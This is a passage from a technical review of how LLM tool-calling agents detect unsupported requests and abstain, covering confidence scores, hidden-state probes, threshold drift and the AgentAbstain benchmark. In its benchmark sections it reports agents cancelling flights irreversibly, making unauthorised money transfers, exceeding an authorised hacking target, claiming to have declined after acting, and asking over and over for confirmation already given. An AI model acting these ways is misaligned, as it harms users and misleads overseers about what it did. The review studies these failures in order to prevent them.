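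The confidence a model states in words or numbers tends to be too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found this with all three prompting methods it compared, and concluded that the scores were useful for ranking but not as probabilities. The size of the error can also depend on the tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the stated confidence of a 3-billion-parameter model on questions it got wrong. Training the model to use web search raised its average confidence from 0.88 to 0.95 on one set of factual questions, while training it to run code lowered the average from 0.97 to 0.87 on a set of competition mathematics problems. These figures are for final answers, not individual tool calls, but they suggest that one threshold on stated confidence may not suit every tool.

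### T-Lens: reading whether a tool fits

All of these scores depend on what the model outputs, and a model can output an unsuitable call with high confidence. Malagnino and colleagues designed T-Lens to measure the fit between tool and request as well as the model's uncertainty. T-Lens needs no labelled examples of bad calls.

T-Lens starts from the *Jacobian lens*, which converts a word into a direction in the hidden state. The further a hidden state lies along that direction, the more strongly the model represents the word. The researchers took six words for a mismatch (irrelevant, unrelated, unsupported, unavailable, inappropriate and mismatch) and six opposites, such as relevant and available. They averaged the directions in each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a single *seed direction*, which should mean roughly "this tool does not fit the request".

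The seed direction could also pick up general uncertainty, so the next step splits it into parts:

1. The *uncertainty* part is whatever the seed direction shares with four directions from earlier work, which stand for ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.
2. The *applicability* part comes from what remains. The researchers built directions from 429 pairs of opposite adjectives in the dictionary database WordNet, and an algorithm picked the ten that together best matched the remainder. Necessary/unnecessary was among the ten in all nine models, and compatible/incompatible in eight.
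3. The researchers discarded the rest, which mostly reflected the particular seed words they had chosen.

When the model proposes a call, T-Lens reads the hidden state just before the answer begins. It measures how far this lies along the uncertainty direction ($u$) and the applicability direction ($a$), and adds the average entropy of the model's tokens ($e$):

$$s = z(u) + z(a) + z(e)$$

Here $z$ converts each number into standard deviations above its average for calls on requests that did need a tool. The system withholds the call if $s$ exceeds a threshold. For Gemma's triangle call, the uncertainty part was higher than for 69% of needed calls, entropy was higher than for 89%, and applicability was higher than for 95%. The total was just above the threshold, so T-Lens withheld the call.

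Malagnino and colleagues tested T-Lens on nine models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, some of them in two modes. They set each score's threshold so that it blocked exactly 5% of needed calls, and counted the share of inappropriate calls that it stopped. They also tested six of the models on adapted versions of two other benchmarks, without changing the directions:

| Score | Berkeley leaderboard | RelyToolBench | MetaTool |
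|---|---|---|---|
| T-Lens | 52.2% | 55.2% | 16.5% |
| T-Lens without entropy | 45.9% | 58.1% | 18.6% |
| Self-questioning | 37.2% | 19.2% | 34.7% |
| Entropy | 34.9% | 15.0% | 6.9% |
| Product | 20.6% | 8.7% | 11.2% |

On the Berkeley requests, T-Lens stopped about half of the inappropriate calls, far more than self-questioning or entropy did. The product did much worse than in the tests by Ye and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.80 for entropy. One reason may be that most of the tests here used models that reason before they answer. Such a model may have already chosen a tool by the time it writes the call, so the call's tokens show little uncertainty. Malagnino and colleagues calculated entropy over the reasoning text where there was any, but the product covers only the call. The two studies also used different models and requests, and only Ye and colleagues counted wrong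 arguments as errors.

The lead on RelyToolBench is less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, which made 68 inappropriate calls. Most of the models made only 6 to 11. T-Lens stopped none of the seven inappropriate calls made by Qwen3-32B.

On MetaTool, self-questioning stopped twice as many inappropriate calls as T-Lens. Each request in that test came with ten plugins that took no arguments, so the model only had to choose one. Malagnino and colleagues suggest that a direct question about the chosen plugin captures this kind of judgement better than a single reading of the hidden state. Self-questioning still missed nearly two thirds of the inappropriate calls.

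A large part of the applicability direction's signal seems to be a general negative judgement, not a specific one about tools. The researchers rebuilt T-Lens 50 times from seed words unrelated to tools, such as "happy" and "unhappy". With thresholds set in advance on separate requests, these versions stopped an average of 53.8% of inappropriate calls, compared with 56.4% for the original, and five of them did at least as well as the original. The choice of words still matters, since random words from a list related to the task averaged only 33.6%.

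A more direct test supports the researchers' interpretation. They took 192 requests and replaced the right tool with one from the same field that had the same parameters but couldn't do the job, much like the sibling tools in SABEval. In all four models, this raised the applicability score by 1.5 to 5.9 standard deviations and raised uncertainty by less. Renaming and rewording the right tool changed both by at most 0.3 standard deviations. Making one of the user's details ambiguous raised uncertainty but left applicability about the same in three of the four models. So the applicability score responds to whether the tool fits, although a direction built from happy and unhappy might respond similarly.

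Splitting the seed direction added only about two percentage points on the Berkeley requests, since the whole direction plus entropy already stopped 50.1%. The main benefit of the split is that it gives a reason for each decision. Of the calls that T-Lens withheld, 68% were inappropriate. The share was 76% when applicability was unusually high, but 51% when the only warning signs were entropy, general uncertainty or conflicting evidence. A system could decline outright in the first case and ask a person to check in the second.

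### Trained probes

With labelled examples of right and wrong calls, a developer can learn the direction instead of building it from words. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the hidden state $h$ and estimates the probability of an error, usually with logistic regression:

$$P(\text{error}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. Malagnino and colleagues trained one for comparison, and it stopped 56.0% of inappropriate calls at the same 5% limit. Using labels raised this share by less than four percentage points over T-Lens.

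Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, reported that a probe of this kind identified faulty tool calls with up to 86.4% accuracy. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, extended the work to 18 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and dropped a few that made too many errors. AUROC was above 0.80 for most of the rest, and about 0.06 higher in the 70-billion-parameter models than in those with around 8 billion. The middle and later layers gave better results than the last one. The mean token probability averaged 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones.

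Probes with an AUROC at this level still raise many false alarms. To catch 90% of the errors, they had to flag about 34% of the correct calls from the largest models and 50% to 60% of those from the smaller ones. If a large model makes 1,000 calls and 110 are wrong, the probe catches 99 of the wrong calls but also flags about 303 correct ones. These probes would suit a system that runs a quick second check on flagged calls better than one that refuses them.

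Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on some kinds of error and tested them on others, such as training on wrong values and testing on invented parameters. AUROC stayed above 0.75 for many of the models, so the probes had learned something more general than one type of mistake. Performance fell more when the dataset changed. Probes for detecting wrong values reached 0.92 to 0.98 on the collection they were trained on, but at most 0.70 to 0.75 when transferred between that collection and the Berkeley requests. The Berkeley categories in this study always include a suitable function, so the results apply to wrong arguments and badly formed calls, and hardly at all to unmatched requests.

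*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests requests that match no available tool. Its probe uses the model's internal state, before the model writes anything, to predict whether it will call a tool anyway. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in six models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The probe also detects wrong arguments once the call is finished, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90.

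The near-perfect figures for unmatched requests probably overstate how well the probe would work in practice. Ke and colleagues sampled eight responses to each request and kept only the requests on which the model erred every time or never. This removed the borderline requests, about 12% of the test set for Qwen3-4B, which are likely the hardest to classify. Some requests came with no tools, and the rest with one unsuitable tool. Qwen3-4B made a call in 53% of the cases with no tools but only 1% of those with an unsuitable tool, while for Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 1% and 23%. For either model, a probe could therefore get many cases right just by detecting whether the tool list was empty, which ordinary software can check.

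Randomly chosen sets of neurons detected errors almost as well as the title's "few neurons" when the sets were the same size. The information therefore seems to be spread widely through the model, so a developer doesn't have to find the right neurons. The position in the text where the reading is taken matters more than the choice of neurons. When the Qwen models reasoned before answering, their hidden states generally gave a clearer signal at the end of the reasoning than at the end of the prompt. Malagnino and colleagues found the same with T-Lens, which stopped 8.6 percentage points fewer inappropriate calls when they took the reading at the end of the prompt.

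A probe can also predict whether the model needs a tool at all. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict from the hidden state whether a model would fail without web search or a calculator. For most of the six open models they tried, this was more accurate than asking the model whether it needed help. Predicting whether the tool would improve the answer was much less reliable. The researchers attribute this to the fact that need depends only on the model and the request, while the benefit also depends on what the tool returns. A probe for need could prevent unnecessary calls, such as using a tool for simple arithmetic, but it can't replace a check on whether the available tool fits the request. For example, the model needs a tool to look up last Tuesday's weather, but a forecast tool won't provide it.

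### A procedure for choosing

No score did best in all of these tests, and most of the models in them were small, so a developer has to compare scores on the system's own model and tools. The comparison can go as follows:

1. Find out what the model makes available. If a closed model returns only text, the options are sampling and asking the model. Token probabilities add the product, minimum and entropy, and open weights add the hidden state.
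2. Run the model on a test set that includes near misses, and label each call it proposes as right, wrong although a supported action fitted, or made on an unmatched request. A few hundred calls of the last kind are desirable, to keep the margin of error small.
3. Calculate the scores that cost nothing extra. For a model that reasons first, calculate entropy over the reasoning text as well as the call. Set each score's threshold at the highest acceptable rate of false rejections, then count separately how many wrong arguments and how many calls on unmatched requests it stops.
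4. Try self-questioning on the same calls, especially if the model chooses from a long list of similar tools. If the hidden state is available, try T-Lens too. Two scores may catch different calls, so test their standardised sum as well as each one alone. Keep an extra score only if the wrong actions it prevents are worth the added time and expense.
5. Train a probe if there are enough labelled calls. Test it on tools that were absent from its training data, since a random split of the requests would hide the loss that Yeats and colleagues found when they changed datasets.
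6. Recalibrate the chosen score if the threshold will come from a calculation of costs. Then set the threshold on new requests, because the score that came first in the comparison may have been partly lucky on the old ones.

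## When the requests or the supported actions change

A designer sets a threshold using one collection of requests, and later requests may be different. Take the assistant from the 1,000-request example, where 100 requests were unmatched, and suppose that new users raise this number to 400. If requests of each kind get the same treatment as before, the same threshold gives these results:

| | 10% unmatched | 40% unmatched |
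|---|---|---|
| Supported request, right action | 720 | 480 |
| Supported request, wrong action | 36 | 24 |
| Unmatched request, acted on | 24 | 96 |
| Supported request, declined | 144 | 96 |
| Coverage | 78% | 60% |
| Selective risk | 7.7% | 20% |

With penalties of 10 for a wrong action and 1 for a false rejection, the total penalty rises from 744 to 1,296. Declining every request would now bring a total penalty of only 600, so the assistant does more harm than good even though its software hasn't changed. The false-rejection rate is still 16%, so a designer who tracked only that rate would see no change.

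Probabilities that were accurate before the change are also wrong after it. If $q$ is the probability that some action fits a request, the odds are $q/(1-q)$. Across all requests, the odds fell from 9 to 1.5, a factor of six. If only the mix of requests changed, the odds for each request fall by the same factor. Suppose a request had a 95% chance of matching some action. Its odds fall from 19 to about 3.2, which is a 76% chance. This correction keeps requests in the same order, so the designer can keep the score and adjust the probabilities. But usually the requests of each kind change too, and then the correction doesn't work.

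### Thresholds tested on new requests

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a BERT model on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset, such as one about news articles. When the model gave its top answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets. A threshold that seemed cautious on SQuAD would therefore be too lenient for the mixture.

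To correct this, they trained a second classifier to predict whether an answer was right from the lengths of the passage and answer and the five highest probabilities. It was trained on examples from SQuAD and one other dataset, then tested on a third. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56.1% of questions, compared with 53.7% when the classifier was trained on SQuAD alone and 48.2% when the system used only the top probability to decide whether to answer. Ranking every right answer above every wrong one would have allowed 74.9%. Training on one unfamiliar kind of question therefore helped with another, especially when the two datasets were similar.

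Every question in that test had an answer in its passage. Kamath and colleagues also tried using the scores to detect questions that the passage couldn't answer, which look much like answerable ones. The classifier scored 54.0% and the top probability 53.1%, while always giving the most common response would have scored 48.9%. A method that copes with unfamiliar requests may therefore still fail to detect unsupported requests that closely resemble supported ones.

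The threshold can also become too strict. Malagnino and colleagues set thresholds to block 5% of needed calls on Berkeley requests that experts had selected, then applied them to the live requests that users had contributed:

| Score | Needed calls blocked | Inappropriate calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| T-Lens | 18.8% | 72.3% |
| Entropy | 15.5% | 58.5% |
| Self-questioning | 18.7% | 62.6% |
| Product | 10.5% | 34.5% |
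| Trained probe | 20.8% | 76.0% |

With its threshold set on requests more like the test requests, T-Lens blocked 6.3% of needed calls and stopped 56.4% of inappropriate ones. If 900 of every 1,000 proposed calls were needed, the stricter filtering would, at these rates, block about 113 more needed calls and stop 16 more inappropriate ones. It would therefore be worthwhile only if making an inappropriate call were at least about seven times as bad as blocking a needed one. T-Lens still stopped more inappropriate calls than entropy, but it also blocked more needed ones, so this comparison doesn't establish which method ranks live calls better.

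The entity linker *DELICATE* provides weaker evidence from two collections of Italian texts. The best threshold for detecting names with no entry was 0.4 in the notebooks of the poet Giacomo Leopardi and 0.2 in the writings of the politician Aldo Moro. Its developers attribute the difference to the share of such names, about 10% in the Leopardi sample and 2% in the Moro sample. That fits the arithmetic above, since a system should decline more readily when more requests are unmatched. But the Moro sample had only 13 such names, and its F1 was low at both the best threshold (0.18) and 0.4 (0.15), so the difference in thresholds may be partly chance.

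The developers then applied the 0.4 threshold to the Italian part of MHERCL, where 29% of names have no entry, and the linker was right on 58.8% of mentions. Replacing the threshold with a language model that could choose one candidate or none raised accuracy to 70.4%. The same replacement had added at most 1.2 points on the first two collections. The threshold was probably too low for MHERCL, though some of the gain may come from the language model choosing better among the candidates.

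### Adding and removing actions

The right response to a request can change even when users ask for the same things. If a developer gives the assistant a tool for adding contacts, "Create a contact labeled mom" becomes a supported request. If the developer removes the texting tool, "Let mum know I'm running late" becomes unmatched, unless the assistant can send the message another way. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) confirms that MetaTool tests this by giving each of 995 requests twice in identical wording, once with a suitable tool on the list and once without.

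Language models are given the list, but they may not decline when the tool they need is missing. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 15 tools and one request for each. When the researchers deleted the tool a request needed, three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters named a different tool for 10, 12 and 13 of the 15 requests.

Changing the list of supported actions also makes some labels in the test set wrong. Adding a tool can make unmatched requests supported, but not the reverse, so the designer has to reread all the unmatched requests. Some supported requests may also have a better action now. After removing a tool, the designer has to reread only the supported requests that relied on it. The designer has to check the training examples in the same way. For example, once there is a tool for adding contacts, training on old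 examples that decline those requests teaches the model to make false rejections.

Most confidence scores need recalibrating after such a change. A threshold on the best tool's score becomes more lenient as the list grows, because each new tool is another chance for an unmatched request to get a high score. If each unsuitable tool independently has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, an unmatched request gets past it 18% of the time with 20 tools and 63% with 100. A threshold on the gap between the top two scores can become too strict if the new tool is a near-duplicate of the right one. Softmax probabilities change because every new option takes a share of the total.

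Token probabilities, self-questioning and hidden states can all change when the tool list changes, because the list is part of the model's prompt. In the test with deleted tools, the hidden state after the deletion predicted the model's replacement choice better than the hidden state before it. The length of the list can also matter. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer, found that showing a model all 158 tools instead of a filtered selection lowered its accuracy from 20.5% to 15.5% and made it less likely to use tools. Only a score that compares the request with a single tool, such as the request's distance from that tool's own examples, keeps its meaning when other tools are added or removed. The threshold on the best of those scores still needs checking after such a change.

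Small edits to a tool may reduce accuracy less than adding another tool does. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 conversations, each with one suitable tool. Adding outdated examples or marketing language to the tool's description lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and renaming or reordering its parameters lowered it by 0.7 points. Adding one similar but unsuitable tool lowered it by 4.7 points. They conclude that developers should watch the growth of the tool list more closely than minor edits. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of a typical addition, because going from one tool to two gives the model a choice it didn't have.

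They also built a repair step that recovered most of the lost accuracy by checking each call and asking the model to correct invalid ones. If the model names no tool, the system asks it again to choose from the list. This was always right in their tests because every request had a suitable tool. When no tool matches a request, the same step could treat a correct refusal as an incomplete call and lead the model to take a wrong action.

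### Estimating error and unfamiliarity together

New requests can bring both more wrong choices among the supported actions and more requests that no action fits. Like Franc, Prusa and Paplham, Narasimhan and colleagues derive a rule that combines the two risks. The system should decline a request $x$ when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})(1-m) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

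$m$ is again the probability that the top action is right if some action fits. The ratio compares how likely $x$ is among unmatched requests with how likely it is among supported ones. The constants $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ weight the harm of declining a supported request and of acting on an unmatched one. They also depend on what share of requests are unmatched, so the designer has to recalculate them when that share changes.

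The ratio is hard to estimate without labelled unmatched requests. One option is to substitute any existing score for how unusual a request is. The other uses unlabelled live requests. The designer trains a classifier to tell known supported requests from live ones, which gives an estimate of $r(x)$, how much more common $x$ is among live requests than among supported ones. If a share $\pi$ of live requests are supported, then

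$$r(x) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

If a request could only be a supported one, the last term is zero and $r$ equals $\pi$. Averaging $r$ over such requests therefore estimates $\pi$, and the formula then gives the ratio for any other request. The probability that some action fits is $q = \pi/r$. For example, if $\pi$ is 0.6, a request with an $r$ of 0.6 is certain to be supported, and one with an $r$ of 1.8 has a one-in-three chance of being supported.

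Narasimhan and colleagues tested both options on image classifiers and compared them by the area under a risk-coverage curve. When the familiar images were CIFAR-100 photographs and the unlabelled images included the same kinds of unfamiliar picture as the test, using the unlabelled images gave the best result on five of seven test sets. When the kinds differed, a version of the first option did best in seven of ten comparisons. A designer who uses live requests should therefore keep the sample recent.

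Near misses are a problem for this method because they resemble supported requests. If few supported requests are clearly distinct from unmatched ones, the estimate of $\pi$ will be too high, and the system will act too often. The known supported requests should also come from real users, so that writing style doesn't distinguish them from the other requests.

### Labelling live requests and resetting the threshold

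To keep the threshold suitable, the designer should regularly label random samples of the requests the system acted on and the requests it declined. Suppose the system acts on 600 of every 1,000 requests, and the designer labels 200 from each group. In the first sample, 40 requests got a wrong action and 168 were supported. In the second, 48 were supported. Scaled to 1,000 requests, this gives 120 wrong actions, 504 supported requests acted on and 96 supported requests declined. Selective risk is 120 out of 600, or 20%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. The false-rejection rate is 96 out of 600, or 16%.

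Coverage can be measured without labels, so a sudden drop is a useful early warning. A drop can have two causes, which call for opposite changes to the threshold. If more requests match no supported action, as in the reworked example, the threshold should probably go up. If supported requests are scoring lower, as seems to have happened with the live Berkeley requests, it should probably go down. The labels show which cause applies, because the false-rejection rate rises only in the second case.

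The designer can then choose a new threshold on one part of the labelled sample and check both error rates on the rest. When recent labels are scarce, older ones can help. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, propose giving each past run of an agent a weight $w_i$ according to its similarity to current runs. They measure how much evidence remains by the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

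With 400 equally weighted runs, the effective sample size is 400. If 20 of them share nearly all the weight equally, it is about 20, and the threshold depends on very little evidence. Weighting also can't make up for a kind of request that the old sample lacks.

With enough new labels, retraining the model may work better than adjusting its scores. When Kamath and colleagues had examples from the same dataset as the new test questions, they got a better risk-coverage curve by adding those examples to the model's training data than by using them to train the second classifier. The retrained model needs its own threshold.

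### Finding the missing actions

Declined requests can also indicate which action to add next. Similarly, in entity linking, mentions of the same missing person or thing can be grouped so that the knowledge base gains one new entry for them. *NASTyLinker* (Heist and Paulheim, 2023) does this by comparing mentions with each other as well as with the known entries.

Their method adapts readily to requests and tools. Suppose "Text Sam that I'm late" has a similarity of 0.9 to the texting tool, "Save Sam's number" has a similarity of 0.8 to that request, and "Add Sam to my contacts" has a similarity of 0.9 to "Save Sam's number". The steps are:

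1. Put two requests in the same group if their similarity is above a threshold, such as 0.75. All three requests end up together because each is linked to the next.
2. Attach any tool that is similar enough to a request in the group. Here, that is the texting tool.
3. Multiply the similarities along the path from each request to the tool. This gives 0.9 for the text message, 0.72 for saving the number and 0.648 for adding the contact. If a group has several tools, assign each request to the tool with the highest product.
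4. Separate the requests whose highest product is below another threshold, here also 0.75, and group them again. The two requests about contacts form a group with no tool, which suggests a missing action.

Heist and Paulheim applied their method to 38 million names in Wikipedia's lists and tables. It found 13.4 million mentions with no entry and grouped them into 7.6 million missing entities. The run took 62 hours, including only 45 minutes for the grouping. In a manual check of a sample, 71 of 78 groups for missing entities (91%) were correct.

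However, those groups averaged only 1.7 mentions, and small groups are easier to get right. On another dataset, where missing entities averaged 4.6 mentions, the method's F1 for them was 0.44, compared with 0.90 for known entities. These results are only moderately encouraging, because a developer looking for missing actions cares most about large groups.

Requests are also harder to group than names. "Add Sam to my contacts" and "Delete Sam from my contacts" are very similar but need different tools, so a person should read examples from each large group before anyone builds a tool for it. If many declined requests fall into a group that already has a tool, false rejections are the more likely problem, and the developer should first check that tool's description and the threshold.

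## When the mismatch appears during the work

A request can match a supported action and still turn out to be impossible. An agent can see from its list of tools what it can try, but not whether a flight has a free seat, whether a tool is working today or what a file contains. It has to use its tools to find out, and by then it may have done something it can't undo.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a travel agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent has tools for all of this, so the request looks supported. Some leading models cancelled the flight, then found that no suitable seat existed and told the user that the rebooking had failed, leaving the user without a flight.

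### Checking before an irreversible step

The agent had to search for a seat anyway, so searching before cancelling would have added no work. If it had found no window seat, the traveller would still have had the original flight.

Searching first reduces the risk, but someone else may still take the seat before the agent books it. The agent can avoid this by booking the new seat before cancelling the old one. If the booking fails, the traveller still has the old ticket, and if the cancellation fails, the traveller has two tickets instead of none. But the airline may reject overlapping bookings, or the traveller may need the refund to pay for the new ticket. In either case, the agent should explain the risk of cancelling first and let the traveller decide.

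A safe order for most tasks is therefore:

1. Read the whole request for contradictions and missing details.
2. Run every search and check that changes nothing.
3. Take the steps that can be undone, such as saving a draft.
4. Check again anything that may have changed in the meantime.
5. Take the irreversible steps, in the order that does least harm if one of them fails.

The first step would have been enough in one of the researchers' tests. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's conditions for rebooking contradicted each other, even though the conflict was in the request from the start.

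### AgentAbstain's paired tasks

That test is part of *AgentAbstain* (July 2026), the set of 263 task pairs that several earlier figures came from. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the request, the data or the tools. In one pair, the first task is to find the boarding-pass email for a particular booking and save the ticket. The second leaves out the booking code, and the inbox contains several boarding passes, so the agent would have to guess.

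Asking a question counts as declining. An agent has to get both versions in a pair right, so one that always acts or always declines scores zero. An agent that ignored the task and declined with probability $p$ would pass a pair with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

About half of the pairs ask the agent to change something, such as sending an email. For these, software checks the log for the *critical action*, the change the user asked for, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent's final message declines. An agent that should have held back passes only if it did not take the action and its final message declines. The other pairs ask for a report, so the grade depends only on the message. Human annotators disagreed with GPT-5.4 on 4 of 200 messages.

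There are eight kinds of reason to hold back. These are the shares of pairs that the 17 models passed:

| Reason to hold back | Example | When it is visible | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient tools | The tool for a required eligibility check is missing | Before the work | 67% | 96.7% |
| Tool failure | The only suitable search tool always returns an error | During the work | 56% | 76.1% |
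| Emergent risk | Files to delete carry the tag "do not delete" | During the work | 55% | 74.2% |
| Missing detail | The request leaves out the booking code | Before the work | 51% | 69.4% |
| Ambiguous action | "Finalize" an email could mean save it or send it | Before the work | 39% | 53.3% |
| High stakes | The user asks to delete a whole working folder | Before the work | 36% | 53.3% |
| Conflicting constraints | The user wants a nonstop flight with at least one stop | Before the work | 33% | 68.6% |
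| Conflicting evidence | A GPS log gives two locations for the same time | During the work | 28% | 40.0% |

Strictly speaking, a request matches no supported action only when the tools are insufficient, a tool fails or constraints conflict. In the other cases, a supported action might still be right once the user supplies a detail, settles a conflict or confirms a risky step.

Scores did not clearly depend on whether the problem was visible before the work began, but they did depend on the kind of problem. A missing tool or an error message is hard to overlook. Conflicting evidence is probably harder to notice because each result looks normal until the agent compares it with another. To test insufficient tools, the researchers deleted a tool without adding a similar one, so cases with a similar but unsuitable tool could be harder.

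Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall, at 59.5%, effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%, and GPT-4o scored lowest, at 33.0%. Each score has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The software that runs the model also matters. In a different agent program, Opus 4.7's score rose to 64.1%. It correctly declined 92.2% of the tasks it should have declined, up from 79.0%, but completed only 69.5% of the doable ones, down from 76.1%.

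The test only included models available by May 2026, so the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released that September, reports progress on related tests. When a hacking task was difficult or impossible, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra also made false claims about its own capabilities about a third as often. But a model that always stopped would do equally well on the hacking test, so that test can't replace a paired score.

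### Seeing the problem and carrying on

For the three kinds of problem that appear during the work, Liu, Zhang and colleagues looked for the moment when each agent could first have noticed. These are the results for 1,637 runs in which the agent should have held back:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Declined | 62.6% |
| Received a result that revealed the problem, and carried on | 27.6% |
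| Never reached a result that revealed it | 8.6% |
| Took the critical action before the problem could be seen | 1.2% |

About three quarters of the failures came after the agent had the information it needed. A better order of steps would have prevented few of these failures. The cancelled flight is not one of them, because its contradiction was visible from the start. Only the agent could change the simulated data, so no seat could sell out halfway through a task. An agent therefore needs to search before it acts and also compare each result with what the request assumes.

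The models failed in different ways. After a result had revealed the problem, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on 29% of the time and MiniMax M2.5 62% of the time. The GPT-5 models, Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always reached that result. The other models missed it in 8% to 20% of runs, so they would benefit more from a thorough search.

Agents were also no more cautious when a mistake would change something. When they should have held back, they declined in their final messages 63.0% of the time on tasks that involved a change and 62.0% of the time on tasks that asked for a report.

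### Four outcomes

Across all eight kinds of problem, the agents held back and said so in 59.9% of the runs where they should have. In 17.8%, they held back without saying so. In 19.7%, they did neither, and the user got a wrong action or a confident report that the evidence didn't support. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, they took the critical action and then sent a message that GPT-5.4 classified as declining.

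The last outcome is the rarest but probably the most dangerous, because a user who believes that nothing happened has no reason to try to reverse the change. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in about one in ten of the runs where the task involved a change. Some of these messages may not be false, because GPT-5.4, which classified them, was given only the final message and its instructions also counted flagging a problem as declining.

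Some agents recognised a problem but acted anyway. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a tool for verifying a payment was missing, then made unauthorised transfers of $500. In another task, three models tried to send $5 million, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them.

### Task skill and declining

The models completed 80.6% of the doable tasks on average but correctly declined only 59.1% of the others. Completing a doable task didn't make a model more likely to correctly decline its counterpart. Within each model, the correlation between the two averaged −0.10. A model that tends to act rather than decline does better on doable tasks and worse on the others, which could explain the slightly negative correlation.

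Two numbers from signal detection theory separate this eagerness from the ability to tell the tasks apart:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of impossible or unsafe tasks that the model declines, and $F$ is the share of doable tasks that it declines. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means the model separates the two kinds of task better, much as a higher AUROC means a score ranks actions better. A higher $c$ means the model is more reluctant to decline, like a system with a lower threshold for acting.

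GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same $d'$ (1.78 and 1.73), but $c$ is 0.47 for GPT-5.5 and 0.01 for Opus. These values imply that GPT-5.5 declined about 66% of the tasks it should have declined and 9% of the doable ones, while Opus declined about 80% and 19%. A developer could probably move either model's rates towards the other's by changing the prompt, but raising $d'$ requires a better model or more information.

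Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that better task-solving alone won't make agents decline when they should. DeepSeek's results support this, since V4 Pro completed more of the doable tasks than V3.2 but declined less often when it should have, with nearly the same $d'$. Results from other families fit the conclusion less well, because $d'$ rose from 1.49 to 2.06 between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 1.37 to 1.78 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. General improvements in a model may therefore help, even though the share of tasks it completes poorly predicts how well it declines.

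### Checks before each tool call

Two other studies from 2026 approach the same problem differently. *Agentic Abstention*, by Luo, Wen and Wang, adapts existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering, according to Liu, Zhang and colleagues. Some of its tasks are impossible because of the instruction, such as one with a false premise, and others because of the environment, such as a shop that doesn't stock the requested item. It measures whether and how quickly agents stop. In *AgentAbstain*, agents that correctly declined during the work made an average of 0.5 to 2.7 further tool calls after the problem first appeared, depending on the model.

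*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tests a remedy in which software checks every tool call before it runs. The software first checks that the call includes all the required values. It then tries to confirm any fact about the current state that the action depends on, with up to five retries half a second apart. Finally, if the action would commit the user to something, a separate GPT-4o model judges whether the user has authorised it. This model reads the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, so misleading text in the reasoning can't affect its judgment.

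The researchers used 120 scenarios in which the agent should stop and 24 in which the user had supplied whatever was missing. They compared the checks with an agent that had no special instructions and one whose prompt told it when to pause. In each cell, the first figure is the share of risky scenarios in which the agent stopped, and the second is the share of authorised tasks it completed:

| Model | No instructions | Instructions in the prompt | Checks before each call |
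|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

With instructions alone, GPT-4o completed 1 of the 24 authorised tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. Gemini improved on both measures, so a developer can't predict how such a prompt will affect a model without testing it on that model.

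The checks gave the best balance for most models, but they may not explain the whole result. Software that only blocks calls can't make a model more willing to act, so the rise in completed tasks for Claude and Gemini must have another cause, perhaps a difference in the system prompts. There were also only 24 authorised tasks, so each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage points.

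These checks don't test whether the tool suits the request, so they can supplement a confidence score but not replace it. Someone also has to specify the required checks for each tool, which Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider manageable for a small, fixed set of tools but a serious burden for hundreds.

### What a good response contains

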